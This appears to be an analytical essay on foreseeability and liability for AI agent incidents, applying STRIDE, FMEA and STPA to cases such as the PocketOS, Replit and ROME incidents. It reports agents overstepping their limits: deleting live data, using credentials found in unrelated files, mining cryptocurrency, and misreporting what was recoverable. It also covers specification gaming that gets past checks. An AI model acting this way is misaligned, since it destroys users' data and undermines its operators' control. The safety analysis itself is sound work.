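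The deletion turned out to be reversible because, as Abdelwahab explains, Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. A backup is of limited use in an emergency if nobody knows it exists or how long it will take to restore. On Saturday morning, the rental firms suffered the same harm as if the data had been lost permanently.

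Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been restricted. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete volumes. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because Railway's ordinary tokens could be limited to an account, a workspace or a single project, but not to particular actions. A narrower token might have kept the agent out of the live environment, but Crane wanted one that could only manage web addresses.

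Railway already guarded against mistaken deletions on its dashboard. Its chief executive replied to Crane that this deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it. Railway may also have had a direct warning. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a complaint on Railway's help forum that seems to date from about March 2026, the user johanstivenrengifo said that Railway's own agent had deleted a database and its disk when asked only to analyse a connection error.

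PocketOS had warnings too. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a careful reader would have kept another copy elsewhere. Crane lists earlier reports of Cursor agents ignoring instructions, including a bug that a Cursor team member acknowledged in December 2025. Information Age mentions a February 2026 study in which researchers saw agents with access to files and email run destructive commands.

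When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". This is true, but it is a poor defence once people know that coding agents search files. An agent's access includes whatever it can find and use, whether or not anyone meant to grant it. Railway (2026) made a related point when it announced the longer delay, saying that a person "hesitates before a bad command", whereas an agent calls the next tool. However, people sometimes run bad commands without hesitating too.

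### Missing and broken tools

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS both began when an agent ran into a problem. Lemkin's agent got empty results from the database, and Crane's had credentials that did not match. Nothing would have been destroyed if the agents had stopped and reported these problems, but both looked for a workaround and chose a destructive one.

Some faults have less dramatic results. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that normally looks up people's past orders before advising them. When the ordering system limits the number of requests, the agent gives generic advice instead. An agent may also fail to fix a bug because its software doesn't show it all the error messages. The result of a fault depends partly on what else the agent can do, since the coding agents could delete databases while the customer service agent could only give worse advice.

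A missing tool can create risk as well. Replit had no planning-only mode, so whenever Lemkin discussed the app with the agent, the agent could also change it. The agent also lacked access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, which may be why it told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database. In response, Replit gave the agent the documentation and announced a planning mode.

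Developers cannot predict every fault, but they can cause some on purpose in a test system. For example, they could give an agent a wrong password or an empty table, leave a password that grants more access in a nearby file, and see whether the agent uses it.

### Approved steps that add up to harm

Asking people to approve each action helps only if they can recognise a harmful one. Suppose a company keeps three copies of a database, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month. The chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. An agent trying to save money proposes deleting one copy, and an engineer approves because two will remain. The risk of losing the database rises to one in 10,000. A week later, the agent proposes deleting another copy. A different engineer, who has not heard about the first deletion, approves because they mistakenly think two copies will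 remain.

The company now has one copy and a one in 100 chance of losing it, ten thousand times the original risk. Both engineers made a sensible decision about the request they each reviewed. Reading the second request more carefully would have helped only if it mentioned the earlier deletion. The agent's log recorded both steps, but nobody was responsible for reading the whole log.

Ezell and colleagues give a real example from model training. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes had "looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. Developers made these changes rather than an agent, but the case shows how separate checks can miss a joint effect. The three deployment incidents don't provide evidence of such effects, because the main damage in each came from a single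 decision to delete something. Agents could plausibly cause harm through a combination of steps, but this is much less well documented than harm from excessive access.

### Unrequested actions during training

An agent's environment matters even during training, before anyone deploys it. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team using Alibaba's cloud, describes the training of ROME, an agent for programming and other multi-step tasks. During reinforcement learning, ROME could call tools and run code in sandboxes. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

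The agent had used graphics chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which diverted computing power from training and raised training costs. In one case, it had also opened a connection that would have let an outside computer control the server. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, so the team compared the times of the alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

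The agent had not been asked to do this, and none of its tasks required it. *Let It Flow* calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which suggests that they helped the agent achieve some goal. But the paper offers no evidence that mining or the outside connection raised ROME's score. The agent might instead have been repeating patterns from its training data, or running hostile code hidden in a software project. The case is therefore weak evidence for premise 1, that agents take unintended routes because those routes are rewarded.

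The mining incident is better evidence for premise 2. Whatever led the agent to try mining, it needed powerful chips and internet access, and the team controlled both. The team may not have foreseen mining specifically, but it had thought about misuse of the network. According to the paper, the system that runs the sandboxes restricts each one's network access to limit the impact of "misbehaving or compromised agents". Part of that protection was missing or failed.

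### Sorting the causes of one incident

Ezell and colleagues divide the contributions to an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. Cognitive errors can occur when the agent observes, interprets, decides or acts. These terms describe visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume that the agent thinks as people do.

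Applied to PocketOS, the scheme gives roughly the following picture.

| Factor | What contributed | Who could have examined it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| System: training | Perhaps a habit of working around obstacles | Anthropic |
| System: instructions and scaffolding | Written rules against destructive commands, but no approval step that stopped this one | Cursor, and PocketOS for its own rules |
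| Context: task and information | A routine job with credentials that did not match | PocketOS |
| Context: tools | A powerful token in a readable file, and an interface that deleted immediately | PocketOS for the file, Railway for the token's powers and the interface |
| Cognitive error: interpretation | The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment | Anthropic and Cursor, by testing similar cases |
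| Cognitive error: decision | The agent deleted the volume instead of asking | Anthropic and Cursor, by testing similar cases |

The entries on cognitive errors are the least certain because they rest on what the agent wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself, which Crane calls a confession. A language model can produce a plausible explanation without reliable access to what caused its action. Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes before acting does not always reflect how it reached its decision. A full log might show whether the agent misread information showing that the volume was live, or never looked.

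Some precautions work regardless of why the agent acted as it did. A 48-hour delay would have protected the volume whether the agent had overlooked a label, misunderstood it or ignored it.

### Divided control

In the PocketOS case, each company lacked a different piece of information. Anthropic could not see PocketOS's files. Cursor could not easily tell what a token from Railway allowed. Railway did not know that this token was in a file where an agent would find it, and PocketOS did not know what it allowed.

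Each also relied on assumptions about the others. Railway had built its interface for scripts and assumed that anyone who sent a valid command wanted it carried out. Crane assumed that a token made for managing web addresses could do only that and relied on Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands. These assumptions were not absurd, but the database was safe only if at least one of them was true.

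Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form. One party could not always have inspected the entire route, but often at least one could have recognised the danger in its own part without knowing about the rest. Railway could have seen that a mistaken command could destroy a live volume without knowing anything about Cursor. It also had little reason to expect that only careful scripts would use its interface, since Crane says it had promoted a service for connecting AI agents the day before the deletion. PocketOS could have kept an independent backup without understanding how Claude makes decisions, and Cursor could have made its agent ask before using a credential that nobody had given it.

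Divided control is a weaker excuse in the other two deployments. Replit supplied both the agent and the shared database, while Lemkin could not enforce the freeze and did not know how the data were arranged. Amazon made the coding agent, ran the cloud service and employed the engineers. The relevant knowledge may have been spread among its teams, but Amazon could require them to share it.

The car rental firms were among those who suffered most. They had chosen PocketOS, but they had no say in its coding agent and probably didn't know where PocketOS stored the only recent backups they could use. They had no practical way to discover the risk, so they could not have taken precautions against it.

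Incidents are also hard to judge afterwards because the information is divided. Ezell and colleagues note that developers and deployers hold the detailed logs, while users may be the only ones who know which accounts they let an agent use. Public incident databases rely largely on news reports. The published accounts of these deployments come mostly from people and companies with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Amazon sells AI coding tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a period and give them to investigators on request, although some customers have agreements that prevent the developer from storing any data.

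Premise 2 is weakest when every part looks safe and only the combination is dangerous. In the example of the three database copies, suppose instead that three companies hold one copy each, and that each deletes its own because it believes the other two still have theirs. None of them has a dangerous tool or excessive permissions, and none would find the problem by inspecting its own systems. They could foresee the loss only if one of them had a reason to ask the others what they were about to delete.

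## Threat modelling and hazard analysis before deployment

Engineers have routine methods for raising such questions before a system goes live. Security specialists use threat modelling to work out what an attacker could do. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to search systematically for ways a system can cause harm when nobody is attacking it. Premise 3, that a competent developer could foresee the type of effect, is much easier to defend if one of these methods would have found the effect with reasonable effort.

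*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling as one branch of risk modelling. According to the paper, a risk model needs scenarios that lead step by step from a source of danger to a harm, and estimates of how likely and severe each scenario is. People need the estimates to choose between precautions, but estimates made without scenarios leave out parts of the risk.

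### Threat modelling and STRIDE

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, by which routes, and which defences its authors assume will hold. The storage company's assets include its customer database and the backups. Its attackers might be a criminal gang or a former employee, and their entry points might be a login page or a password on a stolen laptop. The company would probably assume that its cloud provider keeps different customers' accounts separate.

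The standard checklist is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. It stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (being able to deny what one did), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and check for all six threats wherever data crosses from a less trusted part to a more trusted one.

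Several researchers have adapted the checklist to AI. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six headings but widens them, so that tampering includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes "jailbreaking", or persuading a model to ignore its restrictions. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for threats specific to AI agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which concerns an agent that monitors a computer network, finds that STRIDE represents an agent's reasoning and emergent behaviour poorly. An analyst using headings widened to cover jailbreaking is still looking for an outsider, and no outsider was involved in the loss of the company's backups.

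### Hazard analysis with no attacker

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts. For each part, analysts list the ways it could fail and the effects of each failure. In a common version, they rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. For the broken tool that reports every volume as never read, an analyst might choose 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, which gives a score of 126.

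*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI. Its list of failures includes tools that time out or change their interfaces, mistakes in an agent's planning, and organisational weaknesses such as unclear rules about whom to alert. The list would help a developer anticipate faulty tools, but it is less helpful for anticipating side effects when every part works.

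Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in *STPA Handbook* from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The cars, devices and ferries had all worked as their designers intended.

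Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding harm of this sort. Analysts treat safety as a matter of control, and look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances even if nothing had broken. They work in four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system (hazards) would lead to them under the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
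3. For each command, consider whether harm could follow from not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopping it too soon or too late.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might not take effect.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more. However, they are promoting their own method, and their handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops for details of the comparisons.

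### Listing the agent as a source of threat

Either tradition may miss the risk from the storage agent. A security analyst may overlook it because it isn't an attacker and its credentials are valid. A safety analyst who thinks of it as a component may expect it to break down but not to look for a way around an access restriction. Agents sometimes do look for ways around restrictions, as when the PocketOS agent searched unrelated files for a token. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled security software when they met obstacles.

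Organisations already use the term "insider risk" for harm caused by someone with legitimate access. US government definitions cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so they include accidents as well as deliberate acts. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models fit these definitions in every respect except that most existing programmes apply only to people. It goes too far in calling the two risks "functionally indistinguishable", because background checks and the fear of losing a job restrain people but probably do little to restrain a model. Gekker and colleagues point out that agents can also run thousands of probes at machine speed, though they need a person's help to plug in a USB device or read a password in a paper notebook.

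STRIDE is more useful than its critics suggest once analysts list the agent itself as a source of threats. The only assumption behind the last column below is that the agent is trying to get the bill under $9,000.

| STRIDE heading | An outside attacker | The storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as the manager and changes the target | Uses an engineer's password that it found on a disk |
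| Tampering | Alters the list of volumes | Removes a label that blocks deletion |
| Repudiation | Erases the log | Reports the saving without recording what it deleted |
| Information disclosure | Steals the database | Sends files to an outside service to find out what they are |
| Denial of service | Shuts down the live service | Deletes a volume that the live service needs |
| Elevation of privilege | Exploits a bug to become an administrator | Grants itself a permission it lacks |

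Listing the agent also changes which defences matter. A strong login page is irrelevant because the agent already has access. An instruction such as "do not touch live data" may make violations rarer, but analysts must consider what happens if the agent ignores it. Logs and approval steps are reliable only if the agent cannot edit them. But an agent's aim is easier to work out than an outsider's, because its objective is written down. Analysts can look for anything that obstructs that objective and expect the agent to try to get past it.

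*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This follows from its definition of the term, which covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation and diverge afterwards. The storage agent, however, would probably delete backups during a test too, if the test account contained any.

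STRIDE still fits the original loss badly, because the agent deleted two volumes with a permission the company had given it. An analyst looking for a broken rule would find none. STPA should handle this case better.

### An STPA of the storage bill

The company wants to avoid losing data it needs, interrupting its customers' service and overspending. Three hazards correspond to these losses:

- **H1:** The company could not restore data it needs after a failure.
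- **H2:** The live service lacks data it needs to run.
- **H3:** The storage bill is above $9,000 a month.

H1 is a hazard and not yet a loss, because a company can run for months without backups and come to no harm. It may not notice the problem until the database fails. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For H1, the constraint is that the company must always be able to restore the data it needs.

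The control structure has three main lines:

- manager → savings target → agent → delete command → volumes
- volumes → cost and last-read date → agent → projected bill → manager
- database team → backup schedule → volumes

The drawing reveals two gaps. The database team and the agent both control the volumes, but no arrow connects the team to the agent. No feedback to the agent or the manager shows whether a volume holds the only copy of any data.

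The analyst then goes through the four ways the delete command could be unsafe. Each entry has to include the circumstances, because deleting a volume is often right.

| How the command could be unsafe | In the storage example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent keeps volumes that nobody needs while the bill is over budget (H3) |
| Given | The agent deletes the only copy of data the company needs (H1), or a volume in live use (H2) |
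| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes an old backup before the new one is complete (H1) |
| Wrong duration | A clean-up run continues after the bill is under $9,000 (H1, H2) |

Next, the analyst works backwards from each entry to its possible causes. The agent might delete the only backups because its list of volumes shows their cost but not their contents. It might wrongly assume that another copy exists, or the database team might have moved the backups without telling anyone. If a deletion succeeds but returns an error message, the agent might go on to delete more.

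Specification gaming suggests scenarios that an analyst could easily miss in this step by starting from the delete command and thinking only of reasons for a bad deletion. An analyst who starts from the objective will ask what else would lower the projected bill. The agent could shorten the period for which the storage system keeps backups, and the system would then delete them without the agent using the delete command. It could also move volumes to another department's account, which would lower this bill without saving the company anything. STPA covers such cases, since Leveson and Thomas list a flawed way of choosing actions among the causes of unsafe commands, but the analyst needs the objective to identify which flaw to look for. After finding the retention setting, the analyst should add it to the control structure as a second command and repeat the third step.

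| Causal scenario | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot tell that a volume is the only copy | A separate check must find another restorable copy before any deletion |
| The database team does not know about the savings target | The storage system must notify a volume's owner and wait two days before deleting it |
| A successful deletion returns an error | The agent must list the volumes again before deleting another |
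| Gaming: the agent shortens the period for keeping backups | The agent's credentials must not allow changes to retention settings or labels |
| Gaming: the agent moves volumes to another account | The manager must measure the company's total storage bill |
| The agent cannot reach the target safely | The instructions must let it stop and report the shortfall |

This exercise doesn't prove that STPA would have saved the backups, because the analysis was done with the outcome already known. A company with a customer database would surely have listed losing data among its losses, which leads fairly directly to asking what else holds a copy. But many analysts might have missed the retention setting, which is less obvious.

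### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list and change events and send emails. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

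The researchers asked what each person affected by the agent values, and defined losses as harm to those values. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value hearing about changes promptly. The researchers then derived two rules to prevent these losses. The agent must not email details of an event to people who were not invited to it, and it must email each attendee once after every change. Software outside the agent would enforce the rules, so safety would not depend on the agent's judgement. This software would block some actions, require others, allow routine ones and ask the user about the rest.

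Doshi and colleagues then built a mathematical model of the system and had a program check every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result is preliminary, since it depends on correct labels for private data and covers a model of an agent with three tools, not a working product. The comparison shows that the rules would prevent the leak. It doesn't show that the method would lead an analyst to foresee the leak, because the researchers had already chosen it as their example.

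*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) comes closer to testing whether the method finds new causes of harm. Mylius applied STPA to a scenario for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The analysis identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit, including commercial pressure to keep a system running after staff had detected a problem. The comparison somewhat favours STPA because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

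Mylius also reports a pilot at Google, published in 2021, on the reliability of its services rather than on AI agents. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but judgements about what would have prevented past incidents are open to hindsight bias.

Studies of incidents can show analysts which unsafe actions deserve attention. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 22 incidents. In 13, the agent carried on when it could have stopped, and in six it could not have completed its task within its permitted scope. In 20, the environment allowed an effect outside that scope. This last figure is less informative than it looks, because when the environment stops an agent, there is seldom an incident to review.

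Bouke models each attempt at a task as ending in one of four ways: the agent completes the task properly, stops safely, goes outside its scope, or tries again. In the simplest case, the chances are the same at every attempt. If *e* is the chance of going outside the scope and *r* the chance of trying again, the probability that the agent goes outside its scope within *n* attempts is

*e*(1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*).

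Suppose an agent cannot complete its task properly, and at each attempt it has a 1% chance of going outside its scope and a 4% chance of stopping. Over 20 attempts, the probability that it goes outside its scope is about 13%. If the chance of stopping rises to 19%, that probability falls to about 5%, even though each attempt is as risky as before. A hazard analysis should therefore list "the agent does not stop" as a separate unsafe action. Bouke found no published evaluation that reported all the data needed to estimate these chances for a real agent.

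### Risk scenarios in safety frameworks and the EU Code

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit the dangers of their models. Mylius found that these mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method of identifying hazards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes Anthropic's approach in more detail. Anthropic maps catastrophic scenarios, including who might cause them and how, to judge whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. It maps threats again when designing safeguards against misuse, and a third time for security. The institute found no public framework for some other companies.

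The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories commit to identifying systemic risks through a structured process, which answers part of Mylius's criticism. They also commit to writing scenarios for each risk they identify and modelling the risks with "at least state-of-the-art methods". The Code specifically names four risks, including loss of control. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code is voluntary but is the default way for providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

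CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Arnold and Toner's brief, describes the chapter as covering "a range of foreseeable harms". But these are large-scale harms, and the Code binds companies that provide models, not those that use them, so it would not require the storage company to ask what its agent might delete. The model's provider could follow the Code carefully without learning anything about the company's backups.

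Touzet and colleagues find gaps even in the work on large-scale risks. Published scenarios tend to cover one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rarely follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. Most published estimates measure what a model can do, which is only one factor in how much damage it will cause. A coding test, for example, doesn't measure whether a customer keeps its backups on the same volume as its live data.

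### Where the methods fall short

Neither threat modelling nor hazard analysis can show that its list of threats or hazards is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe command "provably complete", which is plausible because a command is either given or not, and its timing and duration are either right or wrong. But the proof covers only the kinds, so the analyst still has to think of the unlimited circumstances in which each command would be dangerous.

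Hazards can also combine to cause new kinds of failure. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents in environments with four hazards, separately and together. Of the kinds of failure that occurred when the hazards were combined, 18.9% had not occurred in any of the corresponding single-hazard runs. An analyst with a list of ten hazards would have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to consider. But hazards often overlap. In one comparison, the reductions in the agents' success rate added up to 67.3 percentage points when the four hazards were tested separately, but the reduction was only 38.2 points when they were tested together, apparently because several hazards caused the same tasks to fail. One precaution may therefore address several hazards, or it may not help because another hazard would have made the task fail anyway.

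A threat model is also unreliable if the defences it assumes don't work. Crane wrongly assumed that a token for managing web addresses could do nothing else, and in July 2026 AI companies found that they had wrongly assumed some test environments were sealed off. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail. A company can also test its assumptions. Crane could have discovered what the token allowed by trying to delete an empty volume with it.

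Even a sound analysis goes out of date. Doshi and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol makes it easy to add tools, which may interact in ways nobody anticipated. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) also describes "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. Engineers who find a two-day wait annoying may cut it to an hour, and six months later the analysis may still list the two-day wait as the main protection for the backups. The company should repeat at least part of the analysis whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or permissions.

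Long lists are also hard to complete and rank. A system with 24 commands has 96 boxes to fill in at the third step of STPA, before anyone writes a scenario. STPA is a worst-case method, so it doesn't show which scenarios are likely, although analysts can rank them by the losses they lead to. FMEA ranks failures by multiplying their scores for severity, likelihood and detection, but this ranking is crude. A failure that destroys the database (severity 10, likelihood 2, detection 5) scores 100, the same as a trivial failure that happens every week (severity 2, likelihood 10, detection 5).

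Whether anyone does the analysis may depend on its cost. Google can easily afford five months of part-time work by two engineers, but a small company would be unlikely to spend that much to reduce a storage bill. It might spend an afternoon, which would be enough for the short analysis above. Language models could do some of the work, but they introduce their own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds, among other things, that it could email a report before errors in the analysis were resolved.

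### Does being on a list make an effect foreseeable?

An entry on a hazard list proves that somebody thought of an effect. Whether a competent developer should have acted on it depends on how specific the entry was and how it ranked against the others. "Data loss" is too broad to help, but "the agent deletes the only copy because its list of volumes does not show contents" points to a specific check. If that entry was among the worst on the list and the check would have taken an hour to set up, the company can hardly claim that the loss was unforeseeable. If it was number 340 of 500, with a score similar to its neighbours', the company has a better excuse for not having dealt with it yet, but is still at fault for producing an unusable list.

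It also matters whether the people who approved the agent understood the list. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes several ways to test this. Before seeing each result from testers who are trying to make the system fail, the decision-maker writes down a prediction and a level of confidence. An expert then describes unfamiliar changes to the system and asks the decision-maker how each would alter the risks. In another exercise, the decision-maker looks for two or three serious errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are.

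The storage company could use a simple version of this by having its database team ask the manager what would change if the nightly copy to a second site stopped. A manager who understood the analysis would reply that the agent might then be able to delete the last copy, and would suspend its permission to delete. The written predictions would also be useful after an incident, whatever legal weight a court gave them, because they would record how likely the danger seemed before anyone knew the outcome.

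The loss would still be foreseeable if a manager could not answer, because a competent person would not approve an analysis without understanding it. A company would also not be excused for having no list if an ordinary engineer would probably have found the danger to the backups in an afternoon. The retention setting is a harder case, because it is unclear how many ordinary engineers would have found it.

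## Unpredictability, and precautions that do not need exact prediction

An engineer with enough time would probably have found the retention setting. A more serious objection to premise 3 is that some accidents would be impossible to foresee, however careful the analysis. If so, developers need precautions that work without identifying each danger in advance, and premise 4 depends on whether such precautions exist and how burdensome they are.

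### Accidents that no analysis would list

Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the fact that every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, operators and surroundings. Designers therefore add alarms, spare parts and other safeguards. But occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because the system's structure makes it inevitable, even if it is very rare.

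The systems most at risk, such as nuclear plants, are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that are hard to see or understand. In a tightly coupled one, failures spread because the process allows no delays and few substitutes. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so engineers can understand how it fails even if they cannot stop the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision.

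Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. According to Perrow, the staff could easily have handled any of these failures separately. Together, they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. An analyst who had listed all four failures would still have had to think of the combination.

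Williams and Yampolskiy apply the theory to AI, arguing that giving AI a larger role in a system makes the system harder to understand and normal accidents more common. Agents can also tighten the coupling, because they act too quickly for people to intervene. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted the live volume in nine seconds.

Fewer developers can use Perrow's theory as an excuse than one might expect. Perrow distinguishes normal accidents from the "vastly more frequent" accidents in which a component fails and somebody could have prevented it. In a pure normal accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong. The Chernobyl explosion, the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were all preventable, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes. Several failures combined in the PocketOS case, but an interface that deletes live data immediately is dangerous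 even without the other failures.

Some organisations run hazardous systems for decades without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a rival theory, high reliability theory, in which this record results from constant training, a strong safety culture and letting the staff closest to a problem make decisions. They also report that Shrivastava and others tried to reconcile the theories by arguing that an inevitable accident may not matter in practice if it is unlikely to happen within the system's working life. A combination of failures with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each day would take about 2,700 years to occur on average. But a company running 10,000 copies of an AI agent in similar conditions could expect the same combination about every 100 days.

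### Opaque models and sudden abilities

Nobody knows what most of the numbers inside a large neural network are for, whereas a nuclear engineer knows what each valve is for. Abungu writes that even developers struggle to explain or predict a model's outputs. Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks perform simple tasks, but have made less progress with large ones, partly because a single artificial neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, whose argument Abungu summarises, asks how a "reasonable person" could foresee what a system will do if its own builders cannot.

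However, people can predict behaviour without understanding what produces it. An owner who knows nothing about a dog's brain can still predict that the dog will chase cats. Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour using only what models did in tests, and their forecasts were usually within a factor of ten. But predictions of this kind assume that the next model will behave much like the last one.

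In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have but smaller ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic tests, for example, scores stayed close to chance as models grew, then rose sharply. If a model can acquire a dangerous ability in this way, testing its predecessor may give no warning.

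Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with independent probability *p*, it succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so steady improvement looks like a jump. Many of the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and his colleagues used measures that gave partial credit.

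This reply helps a developer only if somebody measures partial progress. An agent that needs ten successful steps to break into a server is harmless until it can complete all ten, so a test that records only completed break-ins will show almost nothing until the danger is close.

Later evidence suggests that some jumps are real. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models did no better than chance on certain tasks until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a threshold. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit. That year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on particular tasks. They could sometimes use the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power could do those tasks. Developers may therefore get some warning of a sudden ability, but only if they already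 know which ability to look for.

### Karnow's argument

Curtis Karnow argues in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013) that the behaviour of autonomous machines is unforeseeable. He writes that foreseeability "lies at the heart" of liability for injuries, so existing legal theories are probably insufficient to hold companies liable for selling or using autonomous robots. As Erdélyi and Erdélyi summarise the reasoning in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), a complex robot and an equally complex environment affect each other in non-linear ways, so a small difference in circumstances can make a large difference to the result. On this account, nobody can foresee what the robot will do or what harm it may cause, at least in the sense the law requires.

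Karnow's argument is a stronger objection to premise 3 than Perrow's. Perrow's theory is mostly about unforeseeable combinations of failures, but if Karnow is right, even the type of harm may be unforeseeable. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that other writers also accept that emergent behaviour may cause "genuinely unforeseeable categories of harm".

Karnow's strict definition of autonomy excluded the drones of the time, so the argument did not cover every machine that acts without a person at the controls. Today's agents may well meet the definition. But a system's complexity does not necessarily make the type of harm it causes unforeseeable. Builders know that storms damage roofs, even though the weather is also non-linear and nobody can forecast which roof a storm will damage next winter.

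### Predicting the type of harm

One reply to these arguments is that developers can often foresee the type of harm without foreseeing the path to it, as ImpossibleBench showed. This reply is weakest when a type of harm occurs for the first time. Williams and Yampolskiy give an example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began using adaptive controllers, which continually revise their own model of the machine they control. Some ran smoothly for a long time, then began to oscillate, and later became stable again. Smooth operation gave the controller too little varied information to keep its model accurate, so the model drifted until control failed. The oscillation then supplied the missing information. This happened only when a controller was running a real plant, and Williams and Yampolskiy conclude that designers had no way of predicting it. Engineers now call this effect "bursting"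 and can design against it, but the first engineers to encounter it did not have that knowledge.

### Unpredictability as a known risk

A developer who says that nobody can predict what an agent will do has given a good reason not to let it delete the only copy of anything. Similarly, a chemist who doesn't know what is in an unlabelled bottle keeps it away from the stove. Perrow advised people to abandon, scale back or redesign any complex, tightly coupled system that could cause a catastrophe, rather than accept its accidents as nobody's fault.

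A company can also limit its losses without predicting the agent's behaviour. If the agent's credentials give it access only to test volumes that would cost $5,000 to rebuild, deleting those volumes should not cost the company much more than $5,000, whatever commands the agent runs.

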